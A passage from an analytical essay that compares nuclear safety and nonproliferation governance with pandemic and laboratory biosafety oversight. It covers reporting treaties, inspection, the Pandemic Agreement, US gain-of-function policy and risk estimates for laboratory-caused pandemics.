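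The convention came into force on October 27, 1986, six months and a day after the explosion. It took effect quickly partly because it needed the consent of only three states (IAEA, *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, 1986). It was also easy to accept because it provided for no inspectors and left governments free to run their reactors as before.

The treaty on how to run reactors, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, took much longer. Governments adopted it in 1994, eight years after Chernobyl, and it came into force in 1996. It covers civil nuclear power plants on land. Each party writes a report on its own plants and regulator, the other parties send written questions, and about every three years they meet in Vienna to discuss the answers. The convention sets no penalty for a bad report. Japan had been through several of these reviews before the Fukushima accident of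 2011, so the reviews do not guarantee safety. When Switzerland later proposed a binding rule about upgrading old plants, the parties adopted a declaration of principles instead.

Governments do not always report accidents, but radioactivity is hard to hide. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, and no country reported an accident. Scientists traced the cloud to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel, though Russia denied that anything had gone wrong there. The levels over Europe were too low to harm anyone, so Russia could argue that it had no duty to report. Still, other countries knew within days that there had been a release, and they soon had a good idea of where it came from.

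Public health already had a similar notification rule when COVID-19 began. The International Health Regulations give a government 48 hours to assess an urgent outbreak, and another 24 hours to tell the WHO if it may become an international emergency. But in 2019 the world had no way to detect outbreaks as reliably as the Swedish alarm had detected radiation.

### How safeguards work

Most countries promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 not to acquire nuclear weapons, and IAEA inspectors check that promise. A government declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors visit the sites, weigh and sample the material, and leave seals and cameras behind. For each site and period they calculate:

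unaccounted material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

The result should be close to zero. The IAEA bases its sensitivity on the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might make a bomb. For plutonium, this is eight kilograms.

Material accounting has limits even for plutonium. A large reprocessing plant may handle eight tonnes a year, so a 1% measurement error would leave an uncertainty of 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors at such plants therefore rely heavily on cameras and seals as well as accounts.

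Accounts also cover only what a government declares. Iraq was under safeguards in the 1980s and passed its inspections while it ran a secret weapons programme, some of it at sites inspectors never visited. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme, the IAEA drew up an additional agreement that lets inspectors go to more places and take environmental samples, such as swabs of dust. These work well for uranium. About 0.7% of the atoms in natural uranium are the kind that fissions easily, so dust with a much higher share is strong evidence that somebody has been enriching uranium.

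### The case for a pandemic monitor

Hannon, Schwalbe and Lehtimaki (2024) made the fullest case for borrowing from this system, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, while governments were negotiating a pandemic treaty. Many governments had ignored the IHR, which were already legally binding, and they argued that a new treaty would fail in the same way unless somebody checked whether its members complied. They considered self-reporting inadequate because reports often come late or contain gaps and errors, and peer review inadequate because politics influences what governments say about one another.

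Hannon and colleagues saw three benefits in the IAEA's inspections: other countries gain confidence that a government is keeping its word, they get early warning if it isn't, and the warning gives them a reason to act. But they thought mandatory inspection of outbreak sites had no chance of being adopted. WHO members had shown little willingness to give up sovereignty, and the United States and other rich countries had made clear that they would not join a treaty that subjected them to such inspections.

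They instead proposed an independent body, written into the treaty from the start, to judge whether each government's reports were complete, accurate and on time. It would have its own money and staff and could seek information from charities, international organisations and others outside government. It would have no power to enter a country or punish anyone, but it could say publicly that a government had broken its commitments. They limited its job to reporting and compliance, partly to make it easier for governments to accept.

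Hannon and colleagues based their model of checking on safeguards, but their example of speed was the 1986 notification convention. Inspection and quick agreement do not go together. Governments accepted the convention within months because it did not include inspectors, whereas safeguards developed over four decades, and one of their main weaknesses came to light only through a war.

Their proposal also assumes that accurate reports would measure something useful. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *The next pandemic threat could emerge anywhere* (2025) gives reasons to doubt this. In 2024, 99% of the 196 parties to the IHR filed the compulsory self-assessment, but only 19 had a voluntary evaluation involving outside experts. There would have been 40 to 50 if countries had followed the WHO's recommendation to have one every four or five years. Outside scoring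 had not worked very well either. Some rich countries that did badly during COVID-19 had ranked near the top of the Global Health Security Index, which is compiled independently of governments. An auditor could have confirmed that those countries had the laboratories and plans they claimed, but not whether their leaders would act.

### Viruses cannot be counted like plutonium

Plutonium accounting can tolerate small errors because a few missing grams are not enough to make a bomb, whereas even a tiny amount of a pandemic virus matters because it can multiply.

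Finding a dangerous virus is weaker evidence of a violation than finding highly enriched uranium in a country that has declared none, because viruses also occur in nature. A bat coronavirus found on a farm, for example, may have come from wild bats. Even laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens usually do so for a lawful reason, such as testing a vaccine.

Smallpox oversight comes closest to the nuclear model. The disease no longer exists in nature, and by international agreement only two laboratories keep the virus, one in Atlanta and one near Novosibirsk in Russia. Both governments agreed to open these sites to WHO teams, which inspect them about every two years. Inspectors therefore know where to go, and any case elsewhere would be alarming. Yet in 2014 workers clearing a storeroom at a US government campus in Maryland found forgotten vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s. The inspections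 had never covered that room because nobody had declared it.

Outbreaks are even harder to inspect because they don't start at declared facilities. The IAEA's inspectors have a list of about 1,300 places to visit, but a spillover could happen at almost any farm or market, so the WHO would need a right to enter places that nobody had named in advance. The IAEA has a similar power, called a special inspection, but has rarely used it. In February 1993 it demanded access to two sites in North Korea, which refused and announced the next month that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That is a discouraging precedent for sending a team to an outbreak against a government's wishes.

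A narrower kind of inspection could carry over from the nuclear model, in which visitors check whether a laboratory's work and precautions match what it has declared. They would examine buildings, records and people, all of which stay in place. Such visits might reduce accidents, but they would not prevent natural outbreaks and would probably miss a small group working in secret.

### Why a government might keep quiet

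A government that reports an outbreak may lose trade and tourists within days, as southern African countries did over Omicron. Peru's 1991 cholera epidemic cost the country an estimated $770 million, largely because other countries stopped buying its seafood and visitors stayed away. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response concluded in 2021 that officials from the local to the international level see only downsides in drawing attention to an outbreak.

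A simple model shows how large the incentives would have to be. Let L be the loss a country suffers once the world learns of its outbreak, D the extra penalty if it has tried to hide it, and q the chance that the outbreak dies out before anyone else notices. A government that reports loses L. A government that keeps quiet loses nothing with probability q, and otherwise loses L + D. Reporting is the cheaper choice only if:

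D > L × q ÷ (1 − q)

For a disease with R = 2 and strong superspreading, the chance that an outbreak from a single case dies out is about 0.89. To deter concealment, the penalty would have to be eight times the loss from reporting, which no institution could impose. But officials seldom notice an outbreak at the first case. If ten people are already infected and their chains of infection are independent, the chance that all ten chains die out is 0.89¹⁰, or about 0.31, and a penalty of just under half the loss would be enough. After a reactor explosion, almost any penalty would be enough, because fallout makes the chance of keeping the accident secret close to zero.

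The Panel's 2025 brief found few or no consequences for breaking the IHR, so the penalty is close to zero. Other governments could instead reward the country that reports. If D is zero, compensation has to cover a share q of the loss, about a third in the ten-case example. That may be easier to agree on than a punishment, and nobody would have to prove that a government had lied. The model leaves out the harm the disease does at home and the help a country might get by speaking up, both of which favour reporting. It also treats a government as one person, although a mayor who fears dismissal may keep the news from the capital.

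### What access would have changed in Wuhan

The WHO learned about COVID-19 from public sources rather than a formal Chinese notification. On December 30, 2019, the Wuhan health commission sent urgent notices to hospitals, and the next morning a business news site reported one of them. The Panel's chronology lists three ways word reached the WHO that day. Taiwan's disease control agency saw media reports and wrote to ask about them, the outbreak-watching service ProMED posted a machine translation, and the WHO's office in China noticed a public bulletin from the Wuhan commission. The people and programs that scan the world's news therefore give public health something like Sweden's alarm, but they depend on somebody in the affected country publishing something.

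Sending a team to the outbreak took much longer. On January 1 the WHO asked for more information, on January 15 it agreed on a visit to Wuhan, and on January 20 its first team arrived. That same day, Chinese experts announced that the virus was spreading between people. If cases were doubling every 3.8 days, they multiplied nearly fortyfold between the first alert and the team's arrival. Inspectors with a right to enter within two days might have learned from hospital staff that health workers were falling ill.

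Earlier access might not have led to earlier action, though. When the WHO declared an international emergency on January 30, there were 98 known cases in 18 countries outside China, and its advisers thought it was still possible to stop the virus. Most governments did little until March. The Panel called February 2020 "a lost month" and blamed governments that either failed to grasp the threat or found it easier to wait than to act, which better inspection would not have changed.

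Access matters more for finding out how an outbreak began. Hannon and colleagues note that China at first kept outside investigators away from the early sites and later restricted what they could see. In June 2025, the WHO's advisory group on the origins of the virus reported that China had still not provided many early genetic sequences, or details of safety conditions at Wuhan's laboratories. An investigation that needs a government's consent is weakest when the suspected cause is an accident that would embarrass that government.

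Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, governments accepted nuclear inspectors in return for help with civil nuclear power and some assurance that their neighbours were not building bombs. The treaty exempted the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China from compulsory inspection, although all five later opened some civil sites voluntarily. A pandemic inspectorate could not make the same exemption, because those countries have many of the laboratories that do risky research, and an outbreak can start in any of them. The countries whose backing the system would need would therefore have to accept compulsory inspection, which nuclear safeguards have never required of them. The IAEA can also refer violations to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

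### Verifying the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, making or keeping biological weapons. It has nearly 190 parties but no inspectors. The Soviet Union, which helped create the treaty, violated it on a huge scale.

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Doctors could believe this because anthrax occurs naturally in livestock, and no contrary evidence drifted into other countries. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the military's responsibility in 1992, 13 years after the accident. By comparison, the Soviet government was able to hide the Chernobyl accident for less than three days.

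Attempts to add verification have mostly failed. In September 1986, the same month governments adopted the nuclear notification convention, the parties agreed to exchange information every year about their high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks. The exchange isn't legally binding, and according to the Panel, fewer than half of the parties have taken part in any one year. In the early 1990s, government experts reviewed 21 possible ways to check compliance, and from 1995 negotiators worked on a protocol that would have required states to declare certain facilities and accept visits and investigations.

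The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that inspections would not catch cheating, because the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon, and that visitors might learn the secrets of drug companies and American biodefence programmes. Supporters replied that the visits would at least make cheating harder and more expensive. The first objection had merit, since no inspection of biology can give the assurance that weighing plutonium does. But nuclear safeguards did not catch cheating in Iraq either, and the alternative to the draft was no inspection at all.

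The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group in 2022 with verification on its agenda. In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with the help of AI. Analysing satellite images, trade records and scientific papers could help inspectors decide where to look, but they would still need permission to enter the sites.

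The UN Secretary-General can also order an investigation if a country alleges the use of biological weapons, though the team would normally need the host country's permission. At the start of an outbreak, nobody may know whether the cause is natural, an accident or an attack, so a government that wants to delay an investigation can argue about which organisation should carry it out.

| Regime | What governments report | Who checks | What happens if a government refuses |
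|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | Stocks and movements of nuclear material | Inspectors, with cameras, seals and samples | The IAEA can refer the case to the Security Council |
| Nuclear notification convention | Accidents that may affect other countries | Nobody formally, but foreign monitoring stations detect large releases | Loss of reputation |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | The safety of their power plants | Other member governments | Awkward questions at a review meeting |
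| International Health Regulations | Outbreaks that may cross borders, and their own readiness | The WHO, which can ask for verification; outside experts by invitation | Few or no consequences |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Laboratories and unusual outbreaks, voluntarily in practice | Nobody routinely | Other parties can complain to the Security Council |

### Negotiations since 2020

The Panel wanted governments to adopt a pandemic convention within six months, about as long as the nuclear notification convention had taken. The WHO's members did not agree to start negotiating until December 2021. They first amended the IHR, in 2024. The changes, which took effect in September 2025, include a higher level of alert, an authority in each country to coordinate the rules, and a committee to help governments carry them out. The Panel describes the committee's role as supportive and limited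 mainly to coordination and finance.

Governments then adopted the Pandemic Agreement on May 20, 2025. The WHO describes it as legally binding, but it does not yet bind anyone. It explicitly gives the WHO no power to order a country to change its laws, close its borders or impose a lockdown. In its 2025 brief, the Panel expected members to consider, at their second conference, a mechanism for checking implementation. It expected the mechanism to rely on governments' own reports and to be non-binding. The negotiators left compliance until later, which Hannon and colleagues had warned against.

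No country can sign the agreement until members finish an annex on sharing pathogens. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and in return would get a share of the vaccines, drugs and tests that companies make from them. The main text sets a target for the WHO to distribute 20% of participating manufacturers' production during a pandemic, with at least half of that donated. Developing countries want firm guarantees because they remember waiting for vaccines in 2021 while rich countries bought far more than they needed. The Panel found that fewer than 1% of people in the poorest countries had received a dose by the time of its report. Some wealthier countries worry about patents and slowing research.

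This dispute concerns the incentives to report. A country that expects travel bans after sharing a new virus, and then a long wait for the vaccine, has two reasons not to report it. A good annex might do more for early warning than a team of inspectors. Members missed their first deadline for the annex in May 2026. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), published in November, gives the new target as the World Health Assembly of May 2027. After that, 60 countries must ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

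| | After Chernobyl | After the WHO's COVID-19 alarm of January 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on reporting | In force after 6 months | Existing rules amended, with effect after 5 years and 8 months |
| Broader treaty | Adopted after 8 years, in force after 10 and a half | Adopted after 5 years and 4 months; open for signature after 7 years and 4 months at the earliest |

The usual contrast between 1986 and the present is therefore too harsh on the WHO's members. They took less time to adopt their broad treaty than governments took to adopt the Convention on Nuclear Safety, and their treaty covers much more, including the distribution of valuable goods. They have done worse on reporting, which is simpler, even though they already had binding rules and knew their flaws from experience.

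Political support has also weakened. A UN meeting on September 25, 2026 was supposed to adopt a declaration on pandemics by consensus. The United Nations (2026) circulated a draft in July that called the world insufficiently prepared, placed the main responsibility on individual states and welcomed the Pandemic Agreement. The United States, which has left the WHO, refused to support the draft. *UN Declaration On Pandemic Readiness Appears Headed For General Assembly Approval* (Fletcher, 2026) quotes the American delegate's objections to "divisive ideologies" and to references to the unfinished annex.

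The European Union backed the declaration's main aim but objected to much of the detail. It insisted that companies share their technology only voluntarily, and opposed wording that encouraged governments to override patents in an emergency. It also wanted more accountability for how countries spend the money, according to ABC News' *UN tries to build momentum on pandemic preparedness* (2026). Italy went further, arguing that the Pandemic Agreement and the amended IHR expand the WHO's role at the expense of national sovereignty, although neither gives the WHO a right to enter a country.

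The General Assembly adopted the non-binding declaration on October 12 by 153 votes to three. The United States, Israel and Argentina voted against it, and New Zealand and Paraguay abstained (Global Issues, *General Assembly adopts pandemic declaration, but not by consensus*, 2026). On the same day, the WHO's centre for outbreak intelligence announced a goal of detecting new threats within 24 hours. It may reach that goal by scanning more data, but detecting a signal in Wuhan took less than two days, and other parts of the job took longer.

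### Aviation as a replacement model

By May 2026, the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response had switched its comparison from nuclear power to air travel. *A World Safer from Pandemic Threats* (2026) begins with the airline industry, which became safe by checking for risks before each flight, training for emergencies, and investigating every incident. The Panel wants pandemic monitoring to be as thorough, and proposes six changes.

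The first change is to divide the work by level. National governments would test their own readiness, regional bodies would review their members, and a global body would assess the overall danger and the international agencies. The Panel also wants everyone to agree on what monitoring is for, and to collect a small set of measurements that influence budgets. It would judge countries by their performance in exercises and real outbreaks rather than their plans, and have scientists regularly assess pandemic risk. Finally, it wants monitoring to shift from checking compliance to building "mutual trust and accountability".

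That last phrase is far from the short-notice access the Panel wanted in 2021. The Panel now puts more hope in peer review by neighbours, because it thinks a head of state listens more readily to other leaders in the region than to a global body. Countries had been slow to adopt universal peer review. One field expert interviewed by the Panel warned that countries would reject monitoring they saw as punitive, which is hard to reconcile with Hannon and colleagues' plan to shame governments in public. Neighbours have a strong interest in honest reports, because they are likely to get the disease first. But they may also be allies or rivals, so the worry about politics in peer review applies at least as much within a region.

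Aviation is a better model than nuclear inspection in one important way, because it is built for learning. Airlines make tens of millions of flights a year, so accident investigators can study many minor failures for each crash. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to a NASA programme, and regulators generally waive the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. Under international rules, accident investigations are meant to prevent another accident, not to assign blame. The countries that built and registered the aircraft also have a right to take part, so the country where it crashed does not investigate alone.

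Pandemics are too rare to learn from in this way, but outbreaks are common enough. The Panel favours a target called 7-1-7, under which a country should identify an outbreak within seven days, report it within one more, and mount an effective response within another seven. Health officials can time each step in every outbreak, including the many that would have died out anyway, and find out where the delays are. The target would still be loose for a disease like COVID-19, because cases that double every 3.8 days grow about fifteenfold in the 15 days it allows.

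The comparison leaves out how aviation deals with countries that supervise their airlines poorly. The UN's aviation agency audits each government's supervision and publishes the results. The United States can stop airlines from a badly supervised country from adding flights, and the European Union keeps a list of carriers banned from its airspace. Pilots can therefore admit mistakes without fear, but a government that neglects safety costs its airlines business. Public health reverses these incentives, because a country that never looks for outbreaks faces no penalty, while one that finds and reports a new variant loses flights. Governments could follow aviation more closely by promising in advance to keep trade open with any country that reports an outbreak within a day, and by restricting only countries that hide what they know.

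## Independent regulation and liability for high-risk laboratories

A national government can license and inspect laboratories on its own territory without anyone else's permission, and close them if inspectors find something wrong, as the United States does with nuclear power plants. Some scientists and politicians want the same treatment for laboratories that work with the most dangerous viruses. Genetic Literacy Project (2022) makes the usual comparison: both fields bring benefits and one bad accident in either could be catastrophic, but only nuclear power has an independent federal regulator.

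### Why Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission

In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) the job of both encouraging the new industry and keeping it safe. Critics soon saw a conflict between these two aims. In 1959 a student newspaper, The Harvard Crimson, complained of the AEC's "monopoly of fact-finding and decision-making power".

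The worst dispute was over emergency cooling, which floods a reactor core with water if a pipe breaks. In small-scale tests in Idaho around 1970, much of the water never reached the model core. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) held long public hearings on its cooling rules in 1972 and 1973, and some of its own experts testified that they doubted the rules were adequate. The division that developed and promoted reactors also controlled the budget for safety research, and it gave priority to a new type of reactor. The AEC's regulators therefore had to ask that division for the evidence they needed to judge reactor safety.

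The 1973 oil embargo gave politicians a second reason to reorganize, because they wanted one agency for all energy research. The Energy Reorganization Act of October 1974 abolished the AEC. A new research agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy, took over promoting nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation and got its own research office.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has five commissioners with fixed terms, and no more than three can belong to the same party. A company that wants to build a reactor submits a detailed safety analysis, which NRC staff and a committee of outside experts review, and opponents can ask for a hearing. Under the older procedure, the company needs a permit to build and then a licence to operate, but since 1989 companies have been able to apply for both together. The initial operating licence lasts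 up to 40 years. NRC inspectors work full time at every plant, and the agency can shut one down, as it did at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room.

Separating nuclear regulation from promotion did not immediately produce a tough regulator. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission found that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had kept some of the promotional attitudes of its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission. The NRC's independence isn't guaranteed either. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, and in June he dismissed one of its commissioners.

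### Whether a funder should police its own grants

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds most American research on dangerous pathogens and has played a leading role in deciding which of it is too risky. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, has argued for years that this repeats the AEC's mistake. Hot Air's *Fight over COVID's origins renews debate over gain-of-function research* (2021) relays his call, first reported by the *New York Times*, for an independent body similar to the NRC. Expert witnesses at a 2022 Senate hearing disagreed about solutions, but according to NTD they all thought NIH should stop overseeing its own grants. Esvelt would also bar health agencies from appointing or dismissing their own oversight boards. In *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments* (2026), Moffit and Robert Redfield, a former director of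 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), argue that an independent commission should have the final say on risky grants.

*Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (Snyder, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most detailed plan. At least eight federal programmes share oversight of biological risks, and nobody is clearly in charge. Under the plan, one agency that neither funds nor conducts research would take over this oversight. It would register and inspect laboratories that handle the most dangerous organisms, whoever pays for the work. A separate office would give advice and study which rules help.

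In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus escaped from the Pirbright research site in Surrey, probably through leaking drains, and infected cattle nearby. Britain's agriculture department licensed the site and was also one of its main customers, a conflict of interest similar to that of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. An official review recommended moving inspection to the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, partly because of that conflict.

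Wolinetz (2024), a former head of science policy at NIH, defended the American oversight system against its critics, telling the Senate that it was arguably the most rigorous in the world. Others object to a proposed reform, the Risky Research Review Act, a bill first drafted in 2024 that would create a board able to veto federal funding for life sciences research. The biosafety and biodefence specialists Koblentz, Gillum and Moritz (2024), in *A Risky Review of Research*, calculated that the bill could delay a project by up to 150 days. Agencies would also have to certify every proposal whose applicant had declared it harmless. The bill's conflict-of-interest rules would keep scientists with experience of high-risk research off the board, leaving it short of people who understood the experiments. Koblentz and colleagues also feared that researchers would turn to private or foreign funders,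 who exercise little oversight.

The objection about delay is stronger for biology than for nuclear power. A reactor costs billions of dollars and runs for decades, so its owner can wait years for a review, but a wait that long could use up much of a five-year research grant. Unified rules need not slow research, though. Snyder and colleagues point out that Switzerland, Canada and Britain have more unified rules than the United States and research that is at least as productive. Canada requires a licence for work with most human pathogens, whoever funds it. Its regulator belongs to a public health agency that also runs laboratories, which suggests that strict separation between regulating laboratories and running them matters less than the critics think.

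The concern that work will move to private funders is an argument for licensing, because most American rules on risky biology are conditions attached to federal grants. The NRC's authority, by contrast, covers every commercial reactor. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* finds no overarching federal law with enforceable penalties beyond the Select Agent Program, which covers a list of specified pathogens and toxins. Privately funded research is generally not subject to the other rules. Moving NIH's review to a new board would fix the conflict of interest but would not extend those rules to private funders.

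### American rules from 2014 to 2026

In the summer of 2014, CDC staff may have exposed dozens of colleagues to anthrax that they mistakenly thought they had killed, and workers found the forgotten smallpox vials in Maryland. That October the White House paused new funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent, set up a committee to review proposed research that might make a potential pandemic pathogen more dangerous. NIH chose which projects to send to the committee, and sent only a handful in the first few years. Ebright complained in 2021 that NIH was not screening research as the policy required.

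The Biden administration issued a broader policy in May 2024. West and Bohn (2025), in *NIH’s Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research*, explain that it merged the earlier rules into two categories, one for research that somebody could misuse and one for pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. The policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, but the day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and called for a replacement policy within 120 days. NIH then suspended 40 projects. About half concerned tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), although the disease spreads slowly and is treatable.

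The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated July 20, more than ten months late. It bans federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making an organism more harmful or transmissible and recreating an extinct one. Purely computational work is exempt unless it involves certain foreign organisations. Proposals that might come close to meeting these criteria go to a single review body, which should answer within 90 days and may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project is harmless. A scientist or university that breaks the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

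This policy is stricter than any before it but still falls short of the 1974 split, because the review body only makes a recommendation and the agency that wants to fund the work decides. According to the policy, stopping privately funded research would need new legislation. Meanwhile, the government is using its grants to require universities that take federal money to report risky work funded by others. Bloomfield describes the 2025 order as an attempt to use NIH's $48 billion budget to govern what scientists do "even on their own dime".

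Even some supporters of tighter rules dislike the wording. Huxiu reports that the Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stronger oversight, thinks the policy could be too lax or too strict in practice. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall expects it to discourage infectious disease research in general. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, an officer of the American Society for Microbiology argues for spending on facilities and training instead of banning work that helps detect and treat disease.

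The complaint that the policy is vague is reasonable. The policy counts a surge in hospital admissions or a loss of farm trade as serious harm, which reviewers are to weigh against possible medical benefits. A researcher cannot easily predict what they will decide. Agencies had until mid-November 2026 to explain how they would apply the rules, and universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees. The 2025 suspensions last until the guidance and the review body are both in place.

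Congress could still go further by passing the Risky Research Review Act. A Senate committee approved a new version of the bill by 11 votes to 2 in July 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rand Paul pandemic research bill breezes through Senate homeland security committee* (2025). The bill was still on the Senate's calendar in March 2026 and will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. The earlier version never received a Senate floor vote.

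### Event trees and the Reactor Safety Study

Any regulator has to decide how safe is safe enough, and for that it needs some idea of how likely an accident is. Nuclear engineers estimate this by probabilistic risk assessment. They start with something that could go wrong, such as a broken pipe, and draw an event tree, which branches each time a safety system either works or fails. Suppose a large pipe breaks once in 10,000 years, emergency cooling fails in one such case in 100, and the containment building then leaks one time in ten. The chance of that whole sequence is:

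1/10,000 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1 in 10 million per year

For each branch, engineers draw a second diagram, called a fault tree, that traces a failure back to the pumps, valves and human mistakes that could cause it. They then add up the likelihoods of all the sequences that end in disaster to get the total risk.

The AEC commissioned the first full study of this kind from a team under Norman Rasmussen of MIT, and the NRC published it in October 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*. The study estimated the chance of a reactor core melting at one in 20,000 per year of operation. Its summary compared 100 reactors with meteorites and found that the two were about equally unlikely to cause an accident that killed a thousand people.

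A review panel under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method in 1978 but concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979. Two months later, a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island. The accident improved the study's reputation somewhat, because Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and operator error as greater dangers than the large pipe breaks that regulators had concentrated on.

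Reactors around the world have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and five power reactor cores have melted in the best-known accidents, one each at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, five times the study's rate, although the study covered only two American designs. Multiplying the probabilities of separate failures gives the wrong answer when the failures are not independent, as at Fukushima, where one tsunami disabled the backup power for three reactors at once. Rasmussen's team had a warning of this in March 1975, when a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to cables that served several safety systems.

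### The yearly chance of a laboratory pandemic

Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby applied a very short event tree to laboratories in 2014, in an article calling for a moratorium on creating new potential pandemic pathogens. It has two steps:

chance of a pandemic = chance that a worker catches the virus × chance that the infection spreads widely

The estimate's infection rate comes from American records of work with listed pathogens in laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second highest of four levels. Workers there caught four infections in at most 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. Models of influenza put the chance that such an infection would spread widely at 5% to 60%. Multiplying the two gives each laboratory a yearly chance of between 0.01% and 0.1% of starting a pandemic. If the virus infected a quarter or more of humanity and killed at least 1% of those infected,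 the expected toll would be at least 2,000 deaths per laboratory-year.

The virologist Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory in Rotterdam had done some of the best-known experiments on bird flu, replied in 2015 that such averages were a poor guide to the risk of his work. None of the four infections was influenza. His staff worked in special enclosures, were vaccinated against bird flu, and could get antiviral drugs and go into quarantine after an accident. He estimated that, with these precautions, a pandemic would start from his laboratory less than once in 33 billion years.

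| Estimate for one laboratory | Worker infected, per year | Infection spreads widely | Pandemic about once every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, high | 0.2% | 60% | 850 years |
| Same infection rate, with R = 2 and strong superspreading | 0.2% | 11% | 4,600 years |
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, low | 0.2% | 5% | 10,000 years |
| Fouchier | Far lower, because of extra precautions | Far lower, for the same reason | 33 billion years |

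Different estimates of the chance that an infection spreads widely explain most of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, but they can't explain why even its lowest figure is more than three million times Fouchier's. That gap comes from how much credit each side gives to precautions, and whether those precautions fail independently. A badly run laboratory may have an accident and skip the quarantine for the same reason. Fouchier was right that a national average can overstate the risk in an exceptional laboratory. But by Ord and colleagues' formula for flawed arguments, if one argument in a thousand like his is wrong, and the true risk in that case is Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate, the total risk is one in ten million a year, about 3,300 times Fouchier's figure.

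Ten laboratories at the middle rate would start a pandemic about once every 460 years. This is close to the natural rate of epidemics as intense as the 1918 influenza, so the risk would matter even if the estimate were several times too high.

### What the accident records can support

Reactor analysts can test pumps and valves thousands of times, and similar parts are used in many plants. A laboratory infection more often begins with a person who tears a glove or forgets a step, and nobody has comparable records of how often that happens. For a large study of gain-of-function risks, paid for by NIH and published in 2016, the consultancy Gryphon Scientific had to borrow rates of human error from other industries. It mostly compared the risks of different kinds of experiments and avoided giving an absolute probability.

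Estimates of a laboratory's absolute risk can change greatly between assessments. In 2010 the US Department of Homeland Security estimated a chance of about 70% that foot-and-mouth virus would escape from a planned animal disease laboratory in Kansas and infect animals outside during 50 years of operation. Its revised estimate in 2012 was 0.11%. Designers had improved the building plans in the meantime, but a committee of the US National Academies thought the new assumptions made the estimates artificially low.

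*Written Testimony of Richard H. Ebright* (2024) lists 143 releases that exposed American workers to regulated pathogens or toxins in 2022, and 361 incidents with confirmed exposures in Canada from 2016 to 2022. Most exposures infect nobody, and these counts are hard to interpret without knowing how many hours people worked with which organisms. Infections are more informative. After the first SARS epidemic ended in 2003, laboratory workers caught the virus in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing, in laboratories at the two highest safety levels. The Beijing infections spread to at least six other people before health workers contained the outbreak.

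A laboratory pandemic may already have happened. An influenza strain that appeared in 1977 closely resembled one from about 1950, as if it had been stored in a freezer. Wain-Hobson's *Nuclear Parallels* calls this virology's "Chernobyl moment" and suggests that the strain came from a virus scientists had failed to weaken enough, perhaps for a vaccine. The pandemic killed about 700,000 people. One such event in the 93 years since scientists first isolated human influenza would mean a yearly chance of about 1% worldwide, but with a single case the true rate could be anywhere from 0.03% to 6%. Ebright argues that COVID-19 also came from research, which would roughly double the estimate, but many virologists think the evidence points to animals sold at a Wuhan market.

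Probabilistic risk assessment can therefore help a regulator rank laboratories and find weak steps, but the records cannot support a rule such as "no more than one pandemic in a million years". Better reporting would help, since NIH's present guidelines require accident reports only for work with genetically engineered material. In August, NIH (2026) published a draft policy that would extend reporting to known infections with natural pathogens and to every incident at the two highest safety levels. Analysts would still need the hours worked to calculate a rate.

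### Making laboratories pay for catastrophe

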